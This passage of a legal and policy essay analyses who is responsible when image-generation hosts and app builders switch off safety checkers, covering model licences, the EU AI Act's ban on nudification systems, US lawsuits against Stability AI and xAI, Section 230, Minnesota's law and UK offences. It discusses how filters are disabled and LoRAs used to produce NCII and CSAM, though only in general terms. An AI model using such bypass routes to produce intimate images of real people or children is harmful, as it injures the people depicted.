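| Apache | No | No | No |

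Stability AI's newer Community License also relies on use bans, requiring users to follow the company's acceptable use policy. The company's agreement for customers who want the safeguards turned off on its own service goes further and makes them responsible for moderation.

### One app, two models

Suppose a developer offers a photo-editing app that runs FLUX.2 [dev] on the developer's own machines under the non-EU commercial terms. The developer has turned off the only safety checker, and nobody reviews the images. On the first day, users restore old family photographs.

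The builder has already broken clause 4, even though every picture was harmless. Black Forest Labs could demand that it install a filter or could end the licence. If the builder had used FLUX.2 [klein] 4B instead, it would have ignored the company's advice without breaking its licence.

On the second day, a user uploads a colleague's photograph and gets back a nude. If the model is FLUX.2 [dev], the builder has now also broken Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which forbids customers from making, or letting others make, realistic sexual pictures of a real person without "verified, documented, and informed consent". The builder has also broken its promise in the developer terms that it had any permission needed to submit the colleague's likeness. Black Forest Labs could end the licence and, if the colleague sued the company, claim under the indemnity.

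With the 4B model, the builder may have broken the law, but the Apache licence gives Black Forest Labs no right to stop the builder from using the model.

The position changes if the builder buys its images from a host, because its main contract is then with the host. Using a switch that Replicate documents for all API customers does not in itself break Replicate's rules, and using fal's switch from an account that fal has authorised does not in itself break fal's. The nude breaks fal's ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whatever the model's licence. fal could act against the account through its enforcement process, which includes escalation and appeals.

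| Situation | FLUX.2 [dev] | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Own machines, no filter or review, harmless pictures | Builder breaks clause 4; Black Forest Labs can enforce it | No promise broken |
| Own machines, user makes NCII | Builder also breaks the use ban and its promise about consent; Black Forest Labs can enforce both | No licence promise broken |
| Authorised fal account, harmless pictures | Builder breaks no promise to fal; fal's duty to the developer depends on their contract | No promise broken |
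| Authorised fal account, user makes NCII | Builder breaks fal's rules; fal can enforce them | Same |

A host's rules can require filtering for the Apache-licensed 4B model, even though the developer's licence does not. Neither requires filtering from a builder that runs the model itself.

The end user has also broken an agreement if the builder imposed the terms its licence requires. Black Forest Labs requires commercial customers to bind their users to terms that protect the company at least as well as its own, and to cut off users who break them. Enforcing those terms and cutting off the user both happen after the image has been generated.

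### The person in the picture

The colleague has signed none of these contracts. Black Forest Labs' developer terms and non-commercial licence both deny rights to outsiders, so the colleague can't use them to make the builder run a filter or to make the developer enforce clause 4. The indemnity covers the developer's losses, not the colleague's.

The colleague can still complain. fal has a public form for reporting NCII, and Black Forest Labs asks people to report violations of its usage policy by email. Either company may then choose to act on a contract that the colleague cannot enforce.

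Under the present terms, the colleague has to rely on law outside the contract. In many legal systems, a contract can give an outsider an enforceable right, so a developer could write its licence to let a person shown in NCII claim against a builder that had neither filtered nor reviewed its pictures. Builders would resist a promise to an unlimited number of strangers, and the developer might sell fewer licences. The developer could make the risk more predictable by limiting the right to pictures that a required filter would probably have stopped, but the victim would then have to prove what the filter would have done.

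## The European Union's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has banned some of the AI systems that turn photographs of people into nudes. A person whose photograph is altered this way cannot enforce the developer's licence. But individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

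The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026.

The final wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It adds points (ba), on NCII, and (bb), on CSAM, to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. A new paragraph, 1a, sets separate conditions for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally.

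The regulation doesn't mention disable switches, so how the ban applies to them is a matter of interpretation. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The draft complements its existing guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission describes those as non-binding, with final interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice. The most reliable guide to how the ban treats removable filters, open weights and hosts is therefore the wording of Article 5, read with the recitals (the numbered explanations at the front of the regulation).

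### Which pictures the ban covers

Point (ba) covers realistic pictures, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular use. Consent to a swimwear shoot, for example, doesn't cover a nude version. Under recital 12, a picture can be realistic even if its setting is absurd or the body differs from the person's real one. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies don't count as realistic.

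A nudity checker and the ban cover different images. The checker may block a picture of a museum's marble Venus, which the ban doesn't cover because a goddess is not an identifiable person. The ban also doesn't cover a realistic picture of a real woman in a bikini if no intimate parts show, so it probably doesn't cover some of the pictures that people asked Grok for.

Paragraph 1b adds an exception for editing intimate pictures that already exist. It allows changing the background, adding a caption or adjusting the brightness, but not exposing more of the body or changing the sexual activity shown.

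Point (bb) has no exception for consent and does not require an identifiable child. It uses the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which include realistic pictures of children who don't exist. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that national law provides a limited defence for activities such as criminal investigations and authorised testing.

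A host that allows the switch only on text requests, and not on uploaded photographs, would prevent much NCII, but someone could still ask for CSAM in words alone. The host would need another safeguard against CSAM whenever the checker was off, particularly if the switch also removed the 2022 checker's stricter rule for children.

### Purpose and safeguards

A provider breaks the ban if the forbidden output is the system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and documentation. A website that promises to undress women in photographs therefore breaks the ban. Replicate and fal sell general image generation, and Replicate presents its switch as a fix for mistaken blocks, so the switch alone doesn't make nudification their intended purpose.

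Recital 12 leaves some room for services meant to make intimate pictures of real people, but they should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the person's consent. An adult performer who proved their identity could probably use such a service lawfully. A consent checkbox is not reliable evidence, because anyone can tick it.

A general-purpose system can also break the ban, but only if two further conditions hold. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, "without requiring significant technical modification". The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that output and correct misuse that people observe or report.

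The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) shortens this to putting systems on the market without reasonable safety measures. That summary could mislead a host, because a model that cannot produce convincing nudes of real people or any CSAM doesn't need a checker to comply.

Foreseeability is easy to show for the seven leading image editors that undressed a woman at a plain request in AI Forensics' test. It is harder to show for models whose developers have trained them not to produce such images, because the regulation doesn't set a rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, someone who spends $2 on 200 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A regulator could reasonably call that outcome reproducible, even though a single attempt nearly always fails.

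### Is one request setting a significant technical modification?

A builder who sets `disable_safety_checker` to true almost certainly does not modify the system, because the change alters neither the weights nor the host's software. The host designed and documented the setting and wrote the code that implements it. Article 5 lists "user-facing functionalities" among the features that can make an outcome foreseeable, and the switch is a user-facing functionality for the host's customers.

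A checker that is easy to remove from the host's service can be hard to remove from the builder's app. If the builder leaves it on, an end user would have to break into the builder's server to change the setting.

Retraining a model on explicit pictures looks more like a significant modification, since it takes data, computing time and some skill. Adding a ready-made LoRA is harder to classify. On a host that accepts add-on weights, a customer may only have to name the file, because someone else has already done the skilled work. A host that offers both this option and a switch to disable the safety checker can hardly argue that it could not foresee customers using them together.

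### Is a removable checker an adequate safeguard?

A host could argue that its system has a safeguard, because the checker runs unless a customer deliberately turns it off. It could also cite any other measures it has from Recital 12's list that the switch doesn't affect, such as refusal training, usage restrictions, abuse detection and procedures for acting on reports.

But the safeguards have to prevent the output "reliably", and recital 12 requires providers to consider foreseeable ways round them. A checker can't prevent anything when a request skips it, so the better reading is that the host has to justify its service with the checker off, relying on its other safeguards. If the model readily undresses people and the only other safeguard is a rule against doing so, the safeguards are probably inadequate, because the regulation requires prevention as well as correction.

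Leaving the checker on may not be enough to comply with the ban. According to recital 12, adequate measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Classifiers newer than the 2022 checker exist, so a host that still relied on that checker alone would need test results to defend its choice.

Authorising accounts improves the host's position, but how much depends on how the host reviews requests. Stability AI requires evidence of working moderation, which is a real usage restriction, and the customer's filter can replace the host's. If a host approved every request, authorisation would add little beyond a record of who had applied.

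Even a host that carefully reviews a builder's replacement filter might not satisfy Article 5, which refers to the safeguards that "the system" has. The replacement filter belongs to the builder's app, so a strict regulator might say that the host's own system still has none. Under a more practical reading, the approval process would count as one of the host's "other safeguards", provided that the host retested the filter periodically and withdrew approval when it failed.

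The probable answers for a model that can readily produce NCII or CSAM are as follows.

| Design | What remains when a customer asks for less filtering | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free switch | Whatever else the host runs | Inadequate, unless the rest reliably stops NCII and CSAM |
| Authorised switch | The approved customer's filter, plus whatever else the host runs | Depends on the review and later checks |
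| Tolerance scale with fixed NCII and CSAM filters | The fixed filters | Adequate if those filters work well |
| No checker at all | Only the limits in the weights | Inadequate |

### Who is the provider?

Article 5 bans AI systems. Under a recital in the original Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The greeting-card app is a system built on a model, the FLUX.1 weights. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the clause on scope lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act applies to both wherever they are based, so an American company that sells in the EU is covered.

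On this reading, point (ba) does not cover a developer that uploads only a weights file. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) also thinks it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights.

But developers usually publish more than weights. Black Forest Labs' repository for FLUX.1 includes a script that generates a picture and filters it, and a regulator might treat the weights and script together as a system. Recital 12 gives this view some support. Under it, the corrections expected after somebody bypasses a safeguard depend on how the provider released the system, and the recital gives "open-source releases" as an example. That example would serve little purpose if no open release could be a system.

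Replicate's web page for a model is clearly a system, since it combines a model, a form and a checker under Replicate's name. Its API is less clearly one. Under the original Act, a company can put a model on the market through an API, so a host could argue that it supplies a model and that its customer builds the system. This argument is weak for a host that has added its own checker and a setting to control it. Recital 12 also suggests monitoring and reporting misuse as measures for providers that keep "effective control" of a system through a platform or web interface. Of the parties from developer to end user, the host best fits that description.

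A builder that sells an app under its own name is the provider of that app. If it turns off the host's safety checker, it needs safeguards of its own. The host's service and the builder's app are probably separate systems with separate providers, in which case a finding against the builder wouldn't clear the host.

Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the new rules as making anyone who removes an open model's safeguards liable for the result as a new system. This outcome is sensible and follows from the definition of a provider if the person then offers the altered system to others, but Article 5 contains no such rule. The closest provision is Article 25, under which a company that changes a system can replace the original provider, but it applies to high-risk systems, a different category in the Act. A host therefore can't be sure that responsibility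 passes to a builder who uses the switch, especially since the builder hasn't modified anything.

### Open-source releases and private users

Alexandersson notes that the AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. So an app built on the Apache-licensed FLUX.2 [klein] 4B is not exempt from the ban. The [dev] models would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway, because their free licence forbids commercial use.

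A volunteer's demo on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the product is free. A company that publishes a free demo to attract customers fits this definition better than a student sharing a weekend project, although both demos can do the same harm.

Alexandersson is more confident about LoRAs, and writes that anyone who makes one for undressing people is the provider of a banned system and may not share it in the EU. Such a LoRA certainly has the forbidden purpose, but it is an even smaller part of a system than the model it modifies, so if full weights are not a system, neither is a LoRA on its own. The claim is stronger for someone who offers the LoRA inside a working app.

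Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on its purpose in using the system. A design studio that uses an unsafe image generator for posters doesn't break the ban, even if the provider should have added a filter. Recital 12 also excuses accidental output. The studio would break the ban if it turned off the safety checker to make a nude image of a rival, or if it got round the safeguards of a lawful, well-protected system for that purpose.

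Someone who types a prompt at home is often not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson's claim that generating such a picture on a home computer directly violates Article 5 is therefore doubtful. He also expects national criminal law to deal with most private users, which is more likely. The ban doesn't prevent prosecution under such laws.

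### Should the ban reach further into open weights?

Before the EU settled the final text, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch argued for protecting careful open-source providers. Its brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), supports the ban but argues that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will hold, so punishing providers for every conceivable misuse by others would penalise even those who took reasonable precautions. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted to ban only systems without adequate safeguards, and to place liability on whoever removes them. Koever reports that the organisation also feared excessive liability would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

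This argument helps an upstream developer much more than it helps a host that lets users freely turn off the safety checker. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would spare systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort", and changing one documented setting takes almost no effort. They also call for preventive measures in both the model and the handling of prompts, with regular tests. A developer that publishes weights without any trained safeguard would have a poor claim to the protection they propose.

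In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the ban is too narrow. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, whose pages about particular people link to nudification tools. They would also require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to take precautions.

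Of the members counted, eight, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online, and another 22 had pages on gateway sites. The remaining cases include search results for pages that may have lost their content or never had any. Even eight is serious in a single parliament, but we can't determine from a search for names which model made a picture, or how many cases a stricter rule for open weights would have prevented.

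The two briefs are compatible on hosts, which can refuse a request or close an account at any time, but they disagree about developers that have already released their weights. A law could require developers to filter training data and test a model before release, but it could not usefully require them to restore a filter on someone else's computer.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to most companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). "Small mid-caps", the next size up, get the lower figure for some breaches of the Act but not for breaches of this ban.

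| Company | Turnover | 7 per cent | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small app builder | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized host | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Small mid-cap host | €50 million | €3.5 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €1 billion | €70 million | €70 million |

If a host outgrows the medium-sized category, for example by hiring more staff, its maximum fine could therefore rise tenfold with no change in turnover. Replicate probably can't claim the lower limit because it belongs to Cloudflare, and EU rules on company size generally take a controlling owner into account.

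Alexandersson expects fines on this scale to cause overblocking. A host risks a penalty if it misses an illegal nude but loses at most a customer if it wrongly blocks a statue. The ban doesn't require the host to block the statue, but a general nudity filter is cheaper than a system that can tell real people from invented ones and check consent.

Supervision depends partly on who runs the model. Under recital 31 of the EU regulation, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also made the general-purpose model it uses. If FLUX counts as a general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises Black Forest Labs' own service, while national authorities supervise Replicate's service, which uses the same weights. In Germany, the national authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Koever has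 received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still worked in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and at least two sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight family from Alibaba. Their main precaution was asking users to confirm that they had consent.

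To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture. None rejected it for its content, and six produced a nude for free. This is strong evidence of what the sites can do, but a nude of an invented adult is not NCII, so the test can't prove that the sites would have accepted a real person's photograph without consent. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or a legally protected way to test them with donated real photographs.

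## Lawsuits and statutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The EU's ban was written specifically to prohibit nudification. In the United States, people who want to hold a model's developer responsible for a fake nude have to rely on older laws, which they are now testing in court against Stability AI.

### The suit against Stability AI

In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a federal court in California, alleging that its models had been used to turn real photographs of them into CSAM. In July they amended the complaint to add Stability AI as a defendant. Two more plaintiffs joined at the same time with claims about Grok.

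According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the three original plaintiffs brought the claims against Stability AI. They allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image tools. They argue that Stability AI released a model that could make explicit pictures, with safeguards others could remove, and should have expected nudification apps to result.

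Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, released a later version with stronger restrictions, and removed those restrictions from the next release because users disliked them. The company, however, said it loosened its filter in 2022 because the filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. The first Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, before the Stanford study that found CSAM in the training data, which came out in 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. The plaintiffs will therefore need other evidence of what the company knew at the time.

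The plaintiffs accuse both companies of negligence, defective product design, creating a public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. Two of the claims rest on federal statutes: Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain crimes against children sue for damages, and the Trafficking Victims Protection Act.

The plaintiffs propose two nationwide classes, one against each company, each with a Tennessee subclass. The Stability AI class would cover everyone in the United States whose real pictures as a minor were turned into sexually explicit content through apps built on the company's models. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

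Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has "implemented robust safeguards". This press statement doesn't address the app on the perpetrator's phone.

The latest reported rulings are procedural. In July a judge let women suing xAI over Grok deepfakes stay anonymous (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*), and in September a judge refused to pause such a suit or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Both rulings appear to come from a separate case that does not involve Stability AI, so the plaintiffs' claims about that company are all still allegations.

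### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must first show that Stability AI owed them a duty of care. A company that releases a product generally has to take reasonable care not to injure people, including bystanders. But American law seldom requires one party to control another, and Stability AI can argue that it had no relationship with the app's maker, its user or the girls in the photographs. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they are suing over the company's own decision to release the model.

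A design claim also requires a defective product. Courts developed this law for things like cars and ladders, and it is hard to apply to a file of model weights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, but weights are closer to a component than to a finished consumer good like an app.

If weights do count, Stable Diffusion 2.0 helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that Stability AI could build a more restricted model. The company can answer that the restrictions reduced quality and didn't work reliably.

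Foreseeability is probably the easiest step for the plaintiffs, who say the company knew its models would be used for CSAM "unless appropriate model-level safeguards were implemented". Mostaque's remarks in late 2022 help them because they show he had thought about both child safety and retraining. The remarks are better evidence about later releases than about the first, which was already public when he made them.

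Causation is harder to prove. The plaintiffs have to identify which model the app used, and "Stable Diffusion" is not precise enough because Runway, not Stability AI, published the widely used version 1.5. They also have to show that the model made a difference. Stability AI could argue that the perpetrator would have found another app, and two of the five plaintiffs blame Grok alone.

The company's most natural defence is that somebody else removed the filter and a third person then committed a crime. A later crime doesn't automatically end an earlier party's liability, particularly if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Tennessee's product liability statute similarly protects a manufacturer if an unforeseeable later alteration made its product dangerous. If Tennessee law applies, the dispute over the filter would therefore also depend on whether its removal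 was foreseeable.

How the app's maker got explicit pictures also matters. If the maker only left out the safety checker, the weights could already produce them, and the plaintiffs' complaint about model-level safeguards still applies. If the maker retrained the model on thousands of explicit pictures, Stability AI has a stronger argument that the dangerous product was somebody else's.

The federal claims require more than carelessness. Masha's Law depends on an underlying federal crime, which generally requires a guilty state of mind. The trafficking claim requires that the company knowingly benefited from a venture it knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. That is difficult to show when the developer lets anyone download its weights for free.

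Even if the three plaintiffs succeed, each member of the proposed class would need to know which app made the picture and which model the app used, and most victims know neither. A detector like the one Cui and colleagues used could suggest a model family, but the company would surely contest its accuracy.

The main defence would be weaker for a host with a disable switch, because the host generated the image on its own machines and offered the setting that turned off the filter. The host could still blame the builder for failing to add another filter.

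### Section 230 and pictures made on a host's machines

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the usual defence for American online services. It stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a fake nude on a forum, the forum can usually rely on this defence.

A host that generates the nude is in a different position, because the statute's protection doesn't cover content that the service itself is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. If a user uploads a clothed photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, the model running on the host's machines produces the naked body, which is the harmful part of the image.

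The host could argue that its service is a neutral tool, like a word processor, and that the user is the author of the output. This argument is stronger when the user contributes more, for example by painting most of a picture and asking the model to smooth the edges. It is weak for nudification, where the user contributes almost nothing to the body shown. Section 230 probably doesn't protect the host here, though the question is unsettled.

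Courts have mostly ruled on neighbouring questions:

- In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California applied Section 230 to the suspension of a user's account, even though X had allegedly used AI to choose the account (Morrison Foerster). That is moderation, not generation.
- A Minnesota state court let a case against TikTok proceed because it concerned how the app's features were designed, not particular content, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). A victim could similarly attack the design of a disable switch.
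- In December 2025, a federal judge held that X lacked standing to use Section 230 against Minnesota's law on election deepfakes before anyone had enforced it (FindLaw), so the ruling did not settle what the section protects.

During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that material an AI generates goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected by Section 230. His remark is the closest the Supreme Court has come to addressing the question, but remarks at a hearing don't bind any court.

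An aggregator has a better claim to Section 230 protection than a host, because it passes on images that another company's machines generated. Stability AI's claim is weaker in the Tennessee plaintiffs' case, because they are suing over the design of its own model. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

Hosts don't have to leave the checker off to keep their immunity under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act for what users post. A separate part of the section protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

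### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

American states have passed almost 50 laws on intimate deepfakes. Ding and colleagues point out that several of these laws make it a crime to create such pictures but don't make clear who in the AI supply chain counts as the creator. Minnesota avoided this problem by regulating whoever owns or controls the tool.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program "or other service" from letting users nudify a picture with it or nudifying one for them. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person pictured. The victim can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access,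 download or use.

This wording covers general-purpose hosts because it applies regardless of what a service is for. The attorney general is defending it against xAI, whose image tool also has many harmless uses. A host that turns a customer's uploaded photograph into a nude has nudified an image on a user's behalf, whether or not the customer used a switch to disable the safety checker.

The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as a substantial use of individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This fits editing a photograph by hand much better than it fits a hosted API, even if the host argues that only programmers can use the API. The programmer's skill goes into building an app, which then lets an end user make a nude image of somebody by typing a sentence. It is less clear how the exemption applies to downloadable weights, which take some skill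 to install but may take little to use.

Leaving the nudity checker on wouldn't be enough to comply with Minnesota's law. The law uses the state criminal code's definition of "intimate part", which includes the groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh. The state's lawyers say the law covers a picture altered to show a fully clothed person in a Speedo. A checker that looks for nudity would probably pass that picture, and the EU's ban wouldn't cover it.

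### xAI's challenge and the free-speech objection

xAI sued a few days before Minnesota's ban on AI nudification took effect on 1 August 2026. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI's delay in suing suggested it faced no irreparable harm (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

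That ruling no longer determines whether the law can be enforced, because on 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold during xAI's appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it is unclear which of the company's arguments persuaded the judges.

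xAI's main objection is to what the law leaves out. It doesn't ask whether the person consented, whether the service knew what was happening, or whether anyone shared the picture. It has no exception for art, medicine or politics, and no protection for a service that polices misuse. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing intimate pictures, partly because it had many of these limits.

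Mike Masnick, a critic of Musk, thinks the objection is sound. In Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, he quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who noted that Grok would break the law if it changed her sundress into a bikini in an image at her own request. Masnick worries that a badly drafted law will fail in court and leave people thinking judges have approved of nudification apps.

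The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies that the state is regulating a tool, not speech. People can still take nude photographs of consenting adults or edit pictures by hand. Realistic pictures that nobody would take as fact, such as parody, fall outside the definition. The state argues that laws which act only after somebody shares a picture come too late, because the person is injured when the machine makes the picture.

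The state's last point is its strongest, and also the best argument for requiring a filter. Its claim that the law regulates only a tool is less convincing, because whether an edit is legal depends entirely on what the finished picture shows. Its answer on consent is also weak, because a surgeon can't photograph the result of an operation that hasn't happened yet.

For hosts, the law's most important omission is protection for reasonable safeguards. A host whose filter stops 9,999 out of 10,000 illegal nudes would still be liable for the one it missed. The state points out that xAI knows about abuse on its service, having made over 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026. This is a fair answer to xAI but not to a small host with a good filter and no sign of abuse. If the law applied only to non-consensual images and excused hosts with adequate safeguards, as the EU's does for general-purpose systems,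 it would be easier to defend and would still cover a host that let anyone switch off its only protection.

xAI also has to be careful about how it describes Grok. Calling the pictures its own expression would strengthen its free-speech claim but undermine a Section 230 defence, which depends on the pictures being somebody else's. In this case it has described them as images that users create, and the state has used that description to argue that xAI has no speech of its own at stake.

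### Removing pictures and reporting abuse

Two federal laws apply regardless of the outcome in Minnesota. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required some online services to remove such pictures on request. An older law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

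| | Take It Down Act | CSAM reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Public sites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and those that regularly publish NCII | Companies offering the public online communication, storage or processing |
| What triggers it | A valid request from the person shown, or somebody acting for them | Actual knowledge of apparent CSAM |
| What the company must do | Remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | Report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible |
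| Must it search for such pictures? | No | No |

A host that sells pictures through an API probably has no removal duty under the Take It Down Act, because it returns each picture to the app's builder and runs no public forum. It may have that duty if it adds a public gallery of customers' pictures. A builder whose app lets users post pictures to each other is more likely to have the duty.

Neither part of the Act prohibits privately making a nude image of someone. A man nudified pictures of a group of Minnesota women who knew him. One of them, Megan Hurley, gave the images to her local police and the FBI. She told legislators that "there is no path to justice for us", according to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

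The reporting duty fits an API host better, because running a model for customers is a form of online processing. Realistic generated pictures count as CSAM under federal law, as do pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars.

But a host has this duty only once it knows about an image, and it is less likely to know if a customer has turned the checker off. If the checker flags a picture and an employee sees that it shows a child, the host must report it, so the law places a heavier burden on hosts that check images than on hosts that don't.

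A report may also be of little use. The plaintiffs in the California case allege that a man made about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of his stepdaughter at 11, and that xAI's single report to NCMEC contained only the original photograph and no IP address. The law largely lets companies decide which details to include. NCMEC complained in March that many companies send too little information to act on. Identifiers for end users, like those at fal and Eachlabs, could help supply the missing information.

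### The United Kingdom

British law has separate offences for the person who makes the picture and the company that supplies the tool. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate picture of an adult without their consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. The government brought this offence into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal. It covers the end user who types the request and people who ask for such pictures on forums like 4chan. It is hard to apply to a host, because a company that runs a model automatically usually doesn't intend to make a picture of any particular person.

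The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament in January 2026 that the government would use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools. The proposed offence would apply to companies that supply tools *designed* to make intimate pictures without consent. An app that promises to undress women would be covered. Replicate and fal probably would not be, for the same reason that the switch alone doesn't give them a forbidden purpose under the EU's ban. The announcement doesn't settle the offence's final wording or start date, so a host with British customers would need to check both in the legislation.

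The rules are stricter for pictures of children. Making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child has been a crime in England and Wales since the 1990s, and the law applies to realistic AI pictures. The same bill proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, with up to five years in prison. The offence would not cover a general model such as FLUX, but the word "adapted" means it would cover a LoRA trained to make FLUX produce CSAM, even if the LoRA's maker had never generated a picture.

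## Who is responsible when the filter is off

"Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and an argument about the disable switch can easily go wrong by shifting from one to another. For example, a company can obey every law that applies to it and still be partly to blame for a fake nude. It can also have to pay damages for one that it took every reasonable care to prevent.

Suppose someone uploads a colleague's photograph to an editing app and gets back a nude. The end user, the application builder, the host and the upstream developer all helped cause the picture, because it depended on what each of them did. But each is to blame only if they were also at fault, for example by ignoring an obvious risk. A duty to prevent harm exists before any harm occurs, so a builder with no filter can breach it before anyone misuses the app. Someone who did nothing wrong may still have to pay compensation,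 as an employer may for an employee's mistake.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) breaks down the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and rejects the idea that an AI system can itself be morally or legally responsible for anything, which rules out the image model. A user who knowingly asks for a nude of a colleague is to blame in every case below, whatever anyone else did, but it is harder to determine who else is responsible.

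### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected the two usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole.

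Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) explains why hosts can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done it anyway, which is the most damaging excuse in such cases. Suppose hosts A and B both offer a free disable switch, and a builder uses A's to sell nudes of real people. A points out that the builder would otherwise have gone to B, but B could have said the same about A if the builder had gone there. The excuse would clear both hosts, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Without B, the pictures would have depended on A, so A is a cause of them.

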